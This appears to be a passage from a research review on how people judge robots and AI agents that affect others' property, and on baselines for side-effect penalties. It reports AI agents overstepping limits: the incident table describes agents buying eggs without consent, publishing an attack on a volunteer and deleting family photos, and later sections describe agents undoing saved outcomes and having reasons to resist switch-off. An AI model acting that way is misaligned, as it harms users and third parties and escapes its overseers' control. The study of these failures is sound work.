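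The design may also have made the gap smaller. The researchers told the students to imagine that they were at home and that the laboratory's pile was theirs, so the comparison was partly between real belongings and pretend ones. The students also sorted themselves into groups without knowing it. If one of the first five items the robot picked up was the student's own, the robot dropped it. Otherwise, it dropped one of the laboratory's. Students who were protective of their clothes may have handed them over last, and so seen the robot drop one of the laboratory's items instead.

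The students also rated how much they liked the robot and wanted to use it again. These ratings were lower than the control group's when the robot dropped the student's clothing and higher when it dropped the laboratory's. Gideoni and colleagues say this confirms their prediction that personal failures make a robot less likeable, but they found no significant difference between the ratings for the student's clothing and those for the laboratory's.

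Their second experiment varied how much money participants lost. Forty students each received 140 shekels, about $43, to pay for the robot's time. The robot made the same five mistakes for everyone, such as getting stuck and taking a needlessly long route, but students paid either nothing or 50, 70 or 90 shekels. Trust fell 4.5 points more among students who paid 70 shekels than among those who paid nothing. No other difference was significant. If people judged a robot by what it cost them, trust should have fallen most among those who paid 90. But with only ten students per group, the pattern could be due to chance.

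In a third experiment, the robot misgendered either the participant or the experimenter, and which of them it misgendered made no difference to participants' judgments. But misgendering is closer to an insult than to damage, so this result is weak evidence of how people judge damage to property such as mugs.

### Groceries on the floor

Gideoni and colleagues knew of only one earlier experiment with robot failures that might matter to participants personally. In *Interaction Needs and Opportunities for Failing Robots* (Morales, Carter and colleagues, 2019), 64 people stood across a table from Baxter, a large two-armed robot, while it packed groceries. Everyone saw three failures. In one, the robot damaged property by either crushing a bag of potato chips or pushing the grocery bag off the table. In another, it threatened the participant by either throwing a foam potato past their shoulder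 or waving a cereal box close to them. In the third, it fumbled a cereal box twice, which gave the participant a chance to help.

Of the 32 people who had the chance to help before the other failures, 26 took it, compared with 19 of the 32 who had the chance afterwards. The drop is only just significant ($p = .0497$, one-tailed test for a decrease), and it may not have been caused by the property damage, because everyone who saw the damage first had also seen the robot endanger them. One participant was wary of going near the robot because they were ready to dodge more projectiles.

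The amount of damage may have mattered. After the robot crunched the chips, 12 of 16 people helped, compared with 7 of 16 after it pushed the bag off the table, but this difference wasn't significant. People who saw the bag fall were significantly less confident that they could count on the robot to do its job, rating it 5.31 out of 10 compared with 6.52. Overall trust in the robot did not differ significantly.

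Morales and colleagues did not vary the owner, and it isn't clear who the owner was. The robot greeted participants as if they were customers, but they hadn't bought the food and lost nothing when it fell on the floor. Nearly half of them (31 of 64) also didn't believe the failures were accidents, and people who think they are watching a staged accident with laboratory props have no owner to feel sorry for.

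Danger can also outweigh concern about property. In *Personal Safety is More Important Than Cost of Damage During Robot Failure*, Adubor, St. John and Steinfeld (2017) found that people judged the severity of a robot's failure by the risk to themselves. The researchers had expected them to judge it by the cost of the damage. A guest who sees a robot knock over a stranger's vase may be thinking mainly about how close she was standing. An experiment on ownership would have to keep this danger the same in every version or leave it out.

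### Touching other people's things

Psychology experiments about people's actions have done more to separate ownership from damage. Nancekivell and colleagues describe one in which four-year-olds and adults judged a boy's harmless actions, such as combing a doll's hair. The thing he acted on belonged either to him or to a girl, and the girl either approved or disapproved. When she disapproved, participants found the action less acceptable if the thing was hers than if it was his. When she approved, they found it acceptable whoever owned the thing.

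This is similar to the robot borrowing the neighbour's mug and returning it undamaged, because combing a doll's hair does its owner no harm. The girl's displeasure alone can't explain the result, because she also disapproved when the boy combed his own hair, although people may have assumed that she would be more upset about her doll. But the girl had made her disapproval known, whereas the robot never asked the neighbour. People might judge the robot less harshly for failing to ask than for ignoring a refusal.

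In other studies in the review, children from the age of four were more likely to say that someone needs permission to touch or move another person's things than that someone needs it to draw or think about them. *Children consider costs to owners when reasoning about ownership transgressions* (Smith-Flores, Doerksen and colleagues, 2025) extended this to actions that leave the owner worse off. In the study, 72 children aged three to eight and 72 adults, mostly young, heard about characters who did things with other people's property without permission, and rated each action from 1 (very good) to 4 (very bad). The last two columns come from an unfinished follow-up with 22 children, in which the character was sometimes the owner.

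| Action | Children | Adults | Follow-up: someone else acts | Follow-up: owner acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contact, such as looking at a ball | 2.21 | 2.02 | 2.36 | 1.73 |
| Minor, such as touching crayons or drawing on a notebook | 3.19 | 3.08 | 2.77 | 2.27 |
| Severe, such as eating a cookie or taking a water bottle home | 3.59 | 3.50 | 3.48 | 1.86 |

Smith-Flores and colleagues emphasize that judgments grew harsher as the harm to the owner increased, but the increase was uneven. Adults' judgments shifted by 1.64 standard deviations between no contact and a minor violation, but by only 0.64 between a minor violation and a severe one. Interfering with someone's things at all seems to have mattered more than how much harm it did. The evidence for this would be stronger if every minor violation were harmless, but the published averages combine touching crayons with drawing on a notebook,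 which leaves a mark.

The follow-up is useful because it keeps the action the same and changes who owns the object. Children rated eating a cookie as fine when it belonged to the character and very bad when it didn't, so their ratings depended on more than the act of eating. They also rated looking at an object 0.63 points worse when it belonged to somebody else. That difference is hard to explain by loss to the owner, since people lose nothing when someone looks at their ball. With only 22 children, it may not replicate.

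Permission isn't always necessary, however. Smith-Flores and colleagues cite a study by Stonehouse and Friedman in which both children and adults found it acceptable to repair or replace another person's broken property without the owner's knowledge. Most people would apparently also excuse the robot that glues the neighbour's chipped mug, perhaps because they assume she would have agreed.

### Is ownership only a sign of who bears the loss?

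The reply from outcomes was that an owner matters because she usually bears the loss. We can write it and the permission view in one formula:

$$B = wL + p\,(1 - c)$$

Here $B$ is how bad people judge an action to be, $L$ is the owner's loss, and $w$ is the weight they give to that loss, which may depend on who the owner is. The number $c$ is 1 if the owner agreed and 0 if not, and $p$ is the weight they give to permission. The reply in effect claims that $p$ is zero.

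The doll study is evidence against the reply. Combing a doll causes almost no loss, so $wL$ should be close to zero whoever owns it, but people still objected when the boy combed the girl's doll. A formula with both terms can account for unrequested repairs because the owner's gain makes $L$ negative, and a large enough gain can outweigh the lack of permission.

An experiment about priceless tapestries, also described by Nancekivell and colleagues, is harder to explain with the reply. Spilled bleach is about to ruin five tapestries, and a person can save them by sacrificing a sixth. In one version, the person soaks up the bleach with the sixth tapestry. In another, the person diverts the bleach, which then runs over the sixth. When somebody else owned the sixth tapestry, participants found using it as a sponge less acceptable than diverting the bleach. When the person deciding owned it, participants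 found both choices acceptable.

The other owner loses the same tapestry either way and agrees to neither plan, so $w$, $L$ and $c$ are the same in both versions. If ownership mattered only because it determines who bears the loss, people should have judged the two versions alike. They seem to have objected partly to a person using someone else's property as a tool. In the formula, $p$ would have to be larger when the agent uses the property than when it damages it as a side effect.

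This suggests that people may judge a true side effect on other people's property more leniently than deliberate use of it. A robot might annoy the neighbour more if it grabs her towel to mop up a spill than if it accidentally soaks the towel while diverting the water away from the user's carpet, even though the towel ends up equally wet. However, the agents in the tapestry experiment were all human, and soaking up bleach with a priceless tapestry may seem shocking for reasons that don't apply to towels.

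Loss still matters in these dilemmas. Millar, Starmans and colleagues (2016), in *It's personal*, found that people were less willing to accept directly destroying one object to save five when the objects were personally important. This fits the idea that breaking a mug from the neighbour's late father is worse than breaking one from a supermarket, even if the neighbour permitted neither.

### Loss, privacy and consent in software agents

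For software agents, the evidence is mostly complaints. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 incidents from two public databases of AI failures into 12 overlapping types. Of these incidents, 261 (38%) involved a "boundary violation", in which the agent went beyond what the user understood they had delegated, either by reaching something the user didn't know it could reach or by doing more than the user asked.

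Such incidents can involve different grievances. The table shows some of the incidents that Wang and colleagues describe. They classed the last two as failures of visibility, but in both, an agent also did something its users didn't expect. The final column is this report's interpretation, since the paper doesn't sort the incidents by grievance.

| Incident | Who was affected | Main grievance |
|---|---|---|
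| OpenAI's Operator, asked to find cheap eggs, bought a dozen for about $31 | The user | Missing consent, plus some money |
| Snapchat's My AI denied having a user's location, then named the nearest McDonald's | The user | Privacy |
| Playground AI, asked for a more professional headshot, lightened an Asian student's skin | The user | An insulting change that she hadn't requested |
| An agent built on OpenClaw published a post attacking a volunteer who had rejected its code | A third party | Damage to his reputation |
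| Claude Cowork removed about 15 years of family photos while tidying a desktop | The user | Loss |
| Amazon's Alexa sent a couple's private conversation to the husband's employee | The couple | Privacy |

The egg purchase is the closest case in the table to a harmless violation. The journalist got something for his money, and he complained that the agent had bought the eggs "all on its own", much as the students complained about OpenClaw's unapproved email. But he had asked for cheap eggs and the dozen cost him $31, so he also had reason to object to the price.

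We can't use these counts to judge how much people resent a violation that does no harm. Wang and colleagues left out cases in which the agent caused no actual failure or harm. Databases of this kind also collect incidents that have already drawn public attention, so they are unlikely to include an agent that opened the wrong folder and closed it again. The researchers warn that the numbers describe the public record and don't estimate how common each type of failure is.

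Complaints about reading files show that rules about physical property carry over badly to software. In the children's stories, looking at someone's ball was acceptable, but some students in the OpenClaw study objected to the agent opening unrelated financial documents, even though it only read them. The files were invented, so the students may have been imagining the agent reading their real ones, or they may have thought that an agent should keep to the task whatever the files contain. An experiment could separate concerns about privacy from concerns about permission by having the agent open an irrelevant file that is either confidential or already public. If users objected to both, privacy couldn't be the whole explanation.

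Mittal and colleagues found that experienced users of agents rated exposure of information among the most serious failures. The grievance is easier to identify in these cases, because other people have learned something the user wanted to keep from them. The user may still have every file and may even have authorized the agent to read the information.

The definition of a boundary violation also leaves out the neighbour, because it depends on what the user delegated. An agent that copies the neighbour's photos on the user's instructions has stayed within its boundary, even though the neighbour would have a complaint about both privacy and consent.

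### When the user gains and somebody else pays

The neighbour's interests matter most when they conflict with the user's. The robot can save the user ten minutes by risking the neighbour's mug, and the user may be happy with that. The studies above give only indirect evidence of how people would want the robot to resolve the conflict.

Adults are less strict about ownership than we might expect. Nancekivell and colleagues report that when judging disputes over an object, children tend to favour the owner, while adults often side with someone who is already using it to finish something. Other adults might therefore sympathise with a user whose robot is halfway through a job with the neighbour's ladder. Smith-Flores and colleagues cite a study in which preschool children let someone use another person's property against the owner's wishes if that would prevent harm, which is a much stronger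 reason than saving ten minutes.

In the robot-house experiment, most participants poured orange juice on an absent friend's plant because a robot told them to, although they gained nothing by it. The friend also owned the robot, so participants could reasonably have assumed that the friend approved of its requests. The result therefore may not show that people do little to protect an absent owner's property. A better test would have a stranger's robot make the same request, or have the friend's robot ask participants to pour juice on a neighbour's plant.

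Users may have a selfish reason to want a considerate robot, because other people could blame them for damage their robot causes. Nancekivell and colleagues describe work by Summers and Friedman, who asked people about objects that cause harm, such as a hazardous tree. People blamed owners more than non-owners for failing to prevent the harm. This was true even when both knew the same amount about the danger, and when both were equally free to cut the tree down.

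A household robot is its user's property too, so the neighbour may blame the user for the mug even if nobody could have predicted the breakage. In the tree study, the extra blame disappeared when a law prevented anyone from cutting down dangerous trees. People might similarly excuse a user whose robot had settings only the manufacturer could change, but they would have less reason to excuse one who had chosen the fast, careless setting.

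In all the dilemmas about tapestries and trees, participants judged other people's choices and had nothing to gain from them. People might reasonably say that robots should protect strangers' property and still prefer their own robot to hurry. A researcher could test this by giving everyone the same description of the robot, the mug and the detour, but telling some people that they are the user, some that they are the neighbour and some that they live elsewhere. Each person would say how long a detour the robot should take to keep the mug safe. In another version, the mug would belong to the user.

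The answers would measure how much users care about other people's losses. If users accepted a detour of up to ten minutes to protect their own mug but only four to protect an identical one belonging to the neighbour, they would be giving her loss 0.4 times the weight of their own. Alamdari and colleagues call this weight a caring coefficient. If people in the neighbour's position asked for a fifteen-minute detour, the designer would know how much the two sides disagreed, but would still have to decide whose answer the robot should follow.

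## Compared with what? Inaction baselines and the comparisons people make

A user deciding how far her robot should go out of its way to spare a mug is comparing two things the robot could do. Any judgment of a side effect needs a comparison, and people may not make the one an engineer has built into the robot's penalty. Suppose the user turns on the kitchen tap, goes to answer the phone and forgets the tap is running. Her robot carries a box past the kitchen, detects that the sink is nearly full, and keeps going. Ten minutes later, water floods the floor and warps the boards.

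The robot went past the running tap without touching it. The kitchen is now much worse than it was then, but no worse than it would have been if the user had never bought a robot. A helpful housemate would have turned the tap off. Each of these comparisons is reasonable, but they lead to different judgments about whether the robot did anything wrong.

### Three baselines

In an impact penalty, the engineer chooses the baseline separately from the measure of distance. Krakovna and colleagues compare three baselines:

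| Baseline | What the present room is set against | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The room when the agent began | $s_0$ |
| Inaction | The room as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since it began | $s_t^{(0)}$ |
| Stepwise inaction | The room as it would be now if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action | $s_t^{(t-1)}$ |

Some researchers define "doing nothing" as taking a special action that has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. Others imagine that nobody ever deployed the agent. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out that these two baselines differ slightly, because an agent's mere presence can change things. For example, a robot parked in a doorway gets in people's way even when it is doing nothing.

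If nothing in the room changes by itself, the starting state and the inaction baseline are the same. They differ once the room contains other people, pets or a conveyor belt.

### How each baseline goes wrong

An agent penalized for changes from the starting state has a reason to stop other people from changing anything, which is why agents with this baseline took the diner's sushi away. A household robot with the same penalty might hide the biscuits because the tin was full when it arrived. The simple unreachability penalty didn't cause this problem, but only because in the sushi room it is at its maximum whatever the agent does.

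The inaction baseline removes the reason to interfere, but it can lead to offsetting. This is when the agent undoes its own good work, as when it put the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. An agent that saves the vase is penalized at every later step because the world differs from one in which the vase broke. Suppose the penalty is 1 point per step and the agent saves the vase on step 3 of the 20 in the test. It loses about 17 points if it leaves the vase safe, but if it puts the vase back, the penalty soon stops and it still keeps its 50-point reward for the rescue.

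Agents with no penalty nearly always left the vase safe, scoring 0.98 on a scale where 1 is ideal. Agents with discounted relative reachability and the inaction baseline scored 0, so the penalty caused the damage it should have prevented. Relative reachability without discounting avoids this, because the agent can always put the vase back and so is not penalized for moving it. Versions that penalize gains as well as losses all made the agent return the vase to the belt.

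Lindner and colleagues trace the problem to what designers reward. The designer rewards the agent for taking the vase off the belt but not for keeping it whole afterwards, which is the point of the task. Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2020 that the designer reward every state in which the task remains done. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent overlook the side effects of those states. The agent would also have a reason to resist being switched off, since it would keep receiving reward while it ran. And many tasks, such as keeping a house warm, have no end point to reward.

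Offsetting can do more damage as time passes. Naiff and Goel note that other people may have made decisions based on the change the agent would reverse. If a robot mended the roof three years ago and the user now keeps her photographs in the attic, restoring the leak would ruin them.

Stepwise inaction avoids offsetting because the agent incurs a penalty for each action only once, when it acts. However, a simple version misses delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing at that step, so the breakage is part of the baseline. The engineer can fix this by simulating both worlds further ahead, as in the off-switch test. For any source of value $x$, such as the agent's ability to reach a particular state, Krakovna and colleagues calculate

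$$RV_x(s_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V_x\!\left(s_{t+k}^{(t)}\right)$$

where $s_{t+k}^{(t)}$ is the state after $k$ idle steps and $V_x$ is its value. The weights add up to 1, and those from step $k$ onwards add up to $\gamma^k$. Suppose the robot turns on a tap itself and the floor floods 100 steps later. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the flood counts for about 37% of what an immediate flood would. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it counts for almost nothing.

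Even with these simulations, stepwise inaction gives the agent no reason to undo the hazards it creates. In another example from Krakovna and colleagues, a robot opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The robot incurs a penalty when it opens the door, because the vase would break if it then stood idle. No later action cancels this penalty, so, as Lindner and colleagues explain, the robot incurs it whether or not it closes the door.

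| Baseline | Diner about to eat sushi | Vase the agent has saved | Front door the agent has opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the dish away | Leaves it safe | Has a reason to close it |
| Inaction | Leaves the dish alone | May put it back on the belt | Has a reason to close it |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the dish alone | Leaves it safe | Has no reason to close it |

The first two columns come from experiments, and the last is a thought experiment. Closing the door and putting the vase back are hard to tell apart because both undo an earlier action. Lindner and colleagues distinguish them by their relation to the task. The open door is only a means of getting to the shop, whereas the intact vase is a consequence of success. They suggest using a causal graph of the task to identify the consequences of reaching the goal, and penalizing the agent for interfering with those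 but not for reversing anything else. They leave open how to do this for tasks without a clear goal state.

Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the agent compares a whole multi-step plan with doing nothing for the same period. A plan that included closing the door would then incur a smaller penalty than one that left it open. The agent might still offset within that period, and the penalty would not cover harm that occurred after the period ended.

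### When doing nothing is dangerous

Inaction is a poor standard for jobs that need constant attention. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where the car crashes if the agent does nothing at any moment. The stepwise baseline therefore doesn't penalize the agent for spilling coffee on the seats, since the crash would have spilled it too. Starting the comparison earlier doesn't necessarily help. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent may take over from a human driver when the car is already moving, so doing nothing from the moment it takes over also causes a crash.

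They conclude that a baseline should represent a safe policy, which an expert may need to design. The designer then has to decide what counts as safe. If the policy is to follow the road, the designer must decide how close the car may pass to a cyclist and how hard it may brake with passengers aboard. These decisions involve some of the value judgments that early impact measures tried to avoid.

The paper's argument about values concerns how to measure distance from the baseline. In its example, a chemical plant is penalized by the mass of waste it releases, compared with a plant that isn't running. The agent may choose a process that produces a small amount of toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless oxygen. The choice of baseline raises a similar problem. If the new plant replaces a dirtier one, comparing it with no plant at all penalizes an improvement.

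Small actions can also have large and unpredictable effects, for instance on the weather, so the world after any action differs greatly from the world after inaction. An agent penalised for this difference either does nothing or has such a weak penalty that it can cause real damage. Lindner and colleagues favour Armstrong and Levinstein's idea of comparing the probabilities of outcomes given the agent's actions with their probabilities under the baseline. A robot that walks across a garden changes the exact weather next month but barely changes the chance of a hurricane. When Lindner and colleagues wrote, they knew of no working impact measure based on this idea.

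### What people treat as normal

People must imagine an agent acting differently, and work out what would have happened, to decide whether it could have prevented an accident. They need a standard of conduct to decide whether it should have, and that standard may have little to do with inaction.

Both of the main attempts to define harm for AI systems use a story about golf clubs. In *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022), Alice decides not to give Bob a set of clubs that he would have enjoyed. She has failed to benefit him, but most people wouldn't say that she harmed him. If Alice is a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, however, she harms him by not handing them over. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) add a customer who leaves no tip. They think this harms a waiter in the United States, where tips make up much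 of his income, but not in European countries where he wouldn't expect one. These are the researchers' own intuitions, not survey results, but they are hard to explain if people always compare an outcome with what would have happened if nobody had acted.

The standard can be what usually happens or what ought to happen. The two are the same for the waiter, who usually gets a tip and is arguably owed one. But if every household robot on the market ignored running taps, doing so would be normal for a robot, and the user could still think it should have done something.

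An experiment by Cox and colleagues comes closer to measuring the effect of a default. They used the ultimatum game, in which one person chooses how to divide some money and the other can punish a choice they dislike. The researchers varied which of two divisions was the status quo. *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?*, a later laboratory study, reports that recipients punished selfish choices less often when the selfish division was the status quo than when the fair one was. The money was the same in both cases, so the recipients were responding to more than the outcome. They may have been lenient because the other person had left the status quo in place, or because they took the status quo as a sign of what was acceptable.

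*Omission and commission in judgment and decision making* (Feldman, Kutscher and Yay, 2020) reviews over 35 years of research on action and inaction and uses the concept of normality to connect the findings. If normality explains why people judge inaction more leniently, that leniency should shrink or reverse when action is normal. A study could test this with two versions of a story in which a robot ignores a running tap. In one version, robots of this model always turn off taps they find running, and in the other they never do. The owner gives no instructions in either version, so a difference in blame would come from what people regard as normal. Another pair of versions could state what the manual requires, to separate the effect of common behaviour from that of required behaviour.

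### Is doing nothing neutral?

An agent that never acts incurs no penalty under either inaction baseline. With stepwise inaction this is true by definition, because the agent's action is the same as the one it is compared with. If people judged this way, they would never blame anyone for standing by.

People tend to judge harmful omissions less harshly than harmful acts. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021), a preregistered meta-analysis, combined 49 effects from 21 samples and found an average difference of roughly 0.45 standard deviations in people's judgments ($g = 0.45$, 95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). If the judgments follow a normal curve, about 67% of people who judge the act will be harsher than the average person who judges the omission. The difference is moderate, and many people who judge an omission will still be harsher than some who judge an act.

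The interval is wide, and some tests suggested that studies without an omission effect had gone unpublished, although the effect remained after most corrections for this. It was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for people's own decisions. Consistent with this, the prosocial study found no omission effect in how generous people chose to be. People may still expect others to be lenient about omissions. The same paper describes an experiment by DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban in which people dividing money could get a selfish result by letting a default take effect. They chose this default more often when someone could punish them, even though another option was better.

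People can judge a harmful omission less wrong than the equivalent act and still judge it wrong, as they would if they rated the act 6 out of 10 for wrongness and the omission 4. In the ultimatum game, recipients punished the selfish status quo less often, but they still punished it sometimes. Inaction is also not neutral when someone has a duty to act, as a lifeguard does when a swimmer is drowning. The meta-analysis found some indication that the difference between acts and omissions depends on a person's role and responsibility, but there were too few studies to be confident.

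People may hold robots to yet another standard. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz built on 2015 experiments about a runaway train in a coal mine. The train will kill four miners unless a repairman or a repair robot switches it onto a side track, where it will kill one. The paper summarizes the earlier result as an asymmetry, in which people blame a human more for switching the train but blame a robot more for leaving it alone.

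That summary goes further than the 2015 results, which came from two online experiments with 316 people. Participants expected the robot, more than the human, to sacrifice one miner to save four, and they blamed it more than the human when it did nothing. But they blamed the robot about equally for acting and for not acting. Around 30% of participants also rejected the idea that a machine could be a moral agent. It is safer to conclude that people are much less lenient toward a robot than toward a human for doing nothing, not that they always want robots to step in.

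Later work found limits to this asymmetry. Malle and Scheutz showed people drawings of the agent alongside the story, with 633 participants in the first of three experiments. The asymmetry appeared for a mechanical-looking robot but not for a humanoid one, although the text described both in the same way. An engineer could hardly base a penalty on a preference that depends on the robot's appearance. Earlier work in their laboratory had shown that the asymmetry could also disappear when the wording drew attention to the victims, for example by describing the choice as directing the train "toward the single miner".

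Judgments also depend on whether the death is a means or a side effect. In the 2015 story it was a side effect. In a related study by Scheutz and Malle, the agent deliberately used one person's death to save four others, and people judged the sacrifice worse than inaction for both the human and the robot. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants, in which the agent had to rescue somebody, so doing nothing wasn't an option. People judged a robot more favourably for saving one innocent victim of an accident than for saving two people who had caused it. A robot's duty to save the larger number may therefore be narrower than the train stories suggest. *AI in the Sky*, by Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, studied a military dilemma and concluded that people apply the same norms to artificial agents as to humans but assign them different amounts of blame.

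All these stories involve a choice between some lives and others. A robot can turn off a tap in a few seconds without sacrificing anyone. The experiments give some reason to doubt that people would excuse a robot for ignoring the tap, but they don't show how much people would blame it.

### Harm compared with a default

If inaction isn't always the right comparison, a definition of harm can let the user of the definition choose another. Richens and colleagues compare what the agent did with a default action. Let $a$ be the agent's action, $y$ the outcome, and $\bar a$ the default. In a simplified form of their notation, the harm is

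$$h(a,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a, y)\,\max\{0,\ U(y^*) - U(y)\}$$

where $y^*$ is an outcome that the default action might have produced and $U$ is its value to the person affected. The formula averages how much better off that person would have been, and counts cases in which they would have been worse off as zero.

Their main example involves a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first treatment cures 60% and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. The second cures 80% and kills the other 20%. An agent that looks only at survival has no reason to prefer either. But if the default is no treatment, the first harms nobody, because every patient who dies would have died anyway. Half of the patients the second kills would have lived without it, so its expected harm is $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$. An agent that subtracts harm from expected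 value, with a weight of 1, scores the treatments at 0.8 and 0.7 and prefers the first.

Whether an action counts as harm depends on the default it is compared with. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) objects that if the default is to do nothing, a doctor who refuses to treat any patients harms nobody. Richens and colleagues can answer this objection because they don't require the default to be inaction. If the guidelines call for the first treatment, giving it is the default, and a doctor who withholds it causes harm. For a passing stranger with no duty of care, the default is to walk on. A stranger who does so fails to benefit the patient but doesn't harm them, though Richens and colleagues add that this may still be morally reprehensible.

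Beckers and colleagues use a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. On their definition, an action harms someone if the outcome is worse for them than the default, and if taking that action rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one. They argue that a default action gives the wrong answer when correct conduct goes badly. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare, severe reaction to the drug. If the default is to follow the guidelines, the doctor's action matches it and the measured harm is zero, even though the drug clearly hurt the patient. Richens and colleagues would choose no treatment as the default here, because they take the question to be about the drug and not the doctor's duty. That gives a sensible answer, but the person asking has to know which default fits the question.

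Both definitions also deal with damage that would have happened anyway. Suppose a robot smashes a vase a second before the cat would have knocked it over. With the inaction baseline, the robot incurs almost no penalty, because the vase would have broken without it. Most people would still say the robot broke the vase. Beckers and colleagues get this result by holding fixed the fact that the cat never touched the vase, so the vase would have survived if the robot had left it alone. Richens and colleagues instead leave out the part of the robot's effect that works through the cat. They think which effects to leave out depends on what we want to know, while Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller too much freedom to get the desired answer.

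Judgments of harm also depend on which alternatives the agent is assumed to have had. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead on the motorway. Its standard procedure gives the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over, but the car will crash in 8. It steers into the safety fence and injures him. The manufacturer assumes that the car's only alternative was to do nothing, which would have injured Bob much more severely. The car still harmed him by the paper's definition, but the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob says that the car could also have alerted him, and that he would have steered clear. If he is right, the car harmed him in a stricter sense, because an available alternative would have left him unhurt. The definition doesn't settle the argument, but it shows that Bob and the manufacturer disagree about what the car could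 have done.

### The running tap

In the kitchen, the user turned on the tap before the robot came past, and the robot could have turned it off in a few seconds. Suppose she values a dry floor at 1 and a ruined one at 0.2. The table shows what each comparison implies about the robot that did nothing.

| Point of comparison | Result for ignoring the tap |
|---|---|
| The kitchen when the robot arrived | A penalty for the flood |
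| The kitchen if the robot had never acted | No penalty |
| The kitchen if the robot had done nothing at that step | No penalty |
| Default action: walk past | No harm |
| Default action: turn off the tap | Harm of 0.8 |
| Default wellbeing: a ruined floor | No harm |
| Default wellbeing: a dry floor | Harm |

An impact penalty counts the flood only if its baseline is the starting state. But that baseline penalizes any change, so a robot using it would turn off the tap just as readily if the user were running a bath. With the inaction baselines, the robot would leave both the bath and the flood alone.

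They also treat the rescue as an impact. If the robot turns off the tap, the floor stays dry when it would otherwise have flooded, and a penalty on gains as well as losses counts this against the robot. With the never-acted baseline and a penalty for every step that the floor stays dry, the robot might even turn the tap back on, much as it returned the vase to the belt.

The answers change if the robot opened the tap itself, perhaps to fill a bucket. With the never-acted baseline, the flood counts as the robot's doing, so the robot has a reason to go back and close the tap. With stepwise inaction, it incurs a penalty for opening the tap but gains nothing by closing it. People would probably blame the robot more in this version, because it caused the problem and then failed to fix it.

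The two definitions of harm give different results when several agents ignore the tap. Suppose the neighbour's robot also walks past the open kitchen door. Richens and colleagues could use a different default for each robot, so that only the user's own robot harms her. If the default is a dry floor, Beckers and colleagues' definition could imply that either robot harmed her, provided it had a chance to save the floor by itself. Beckers and colleagues allow the default to vary with the context, so a designer could lower it for the neighbour's robot. But it would be odd if the user's reasonable expectation of a dry floor depended on whose robot was passing.

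The definitions also give different results when a robot does the right thing and it turns out badly. Suppose the robot turns off the tap, the old valve snaps, and the flood is worse than if it had left the tap running. If turning off the tap is the default action, the robot caused no harm on Richens and colleagues' definition. On the other definition it did, because the user is worse off than she would have been with the smaller flood, and much worse off than with a dry floor. She might agree that the robot harmed her and still not blame it. Many people would feel the same way about the doctor and the allergic reaction.

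Most of these comparisons assume that the robot can only turn off the tap or ignore it. Like Bob's car, it could also have alerted somebody. The robot can't tell whether the user has forgotten the tap or is soaking a pan, but the user would know, and calling out to her takes no longer than turning the tap off. If people think of this option when they judge the robot, "I didn't know whether you wanted it on" becomes a much weaker excuse.

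## Do the formal measures penalize what people mind?

Once an engineer has chosen a baseline, the penalty depends on how the measure scores the difference between that baseline and the actual room. In a house where only the robot changes anything, the starting-state and inaction baselines all give the first broken mug the same score. If that score doesn't match how much people mind the breakage, the problem is how the measure scores the difference rather than which of these baselines the engineer chose.

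No published study appears to have computed relative reachability or attainable utility for a set of side effects and compared the scores with people's ratings of the same effects. Researchers have instead tested the measures against their own idea of good behaviour. Shah and colleagues, for example, judged relative reachability by a "true reward" that they wrote for each simulated room. Their results show how closely the measure matches the judgments of the people who designed the test, who may not be typical of people whose belongings an agent might damage.

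### Scores that people have checked

*CAPSafe* (2026), a benchmark of how well robots and other physical agents reason about safety, compared a different kind of score, one for severity, with human judgments. Two language models rated each cause of a hazard from 1 to 10, and their ratings were averaged. People then ranked 30 pairs of hazards, and their rankings agreed with the scores for 28 of them (93.3%). Half the pairs came from neighbouring severity levels, so the comparisons weren't all easy, but with only 30 pairs the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 98%.

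Language models are trained on what people write, so they have had many chances to learn which hazards people fear. The result for *CAPSafe* is no reason to expect relative reachability, which only counts states, to do as well.

When Sufi reviewed the reversibility of a sample of software tools, he rated only 2 as fully restorable, while his and Waghmare's draft had put 31 of them in that class. He was a coauthor and mostly approved ratings that an AI system proposed, so the result doesn't show what ordinary users think. It does suggest that two careful readings of the same tool can differ over whether its effects are reversible, and a formula for reversibility can't settle that disagreement.

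### Scoring the household

Without a study, we can still work out what the formulas imply for the household scene. We calculated the scores in this part ourselves, and no paper reports them. We assume that the objects are independent, so damage to one doesn't affect what the robot can do with the others. We also assume that the robot could reach every combination of their states from the untouched room, and we leave out discounting.

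A mug is either whole or broken. Breaking it makes every state with a whole mug unreachable, which is half of all the states, so relative reachability gives a penalty of 0.5. The penalty is the same for the neighbour's mug and for the leaf, for the same reason.

For attainable utility, suppose the designer has chosen three auxiliary goals: keeping the user's mug whole, keeping the rug clean and keeping the letter private. Each goal is worth 1 while the robot can still achieve it and 0 once it can't. The penalty is the average change across the three. The second column of the table is a guess.

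| Effect | How much people would mind | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rug dirtied, and the robot can clean it | A little | 0 | 0 |
| Rug dirtied, and only the user can clean it | Somewhat | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| User's mug broken | Somewhat | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Neighbour's mug broken | Somewhat, perhaps more | 0.5 | 0 |
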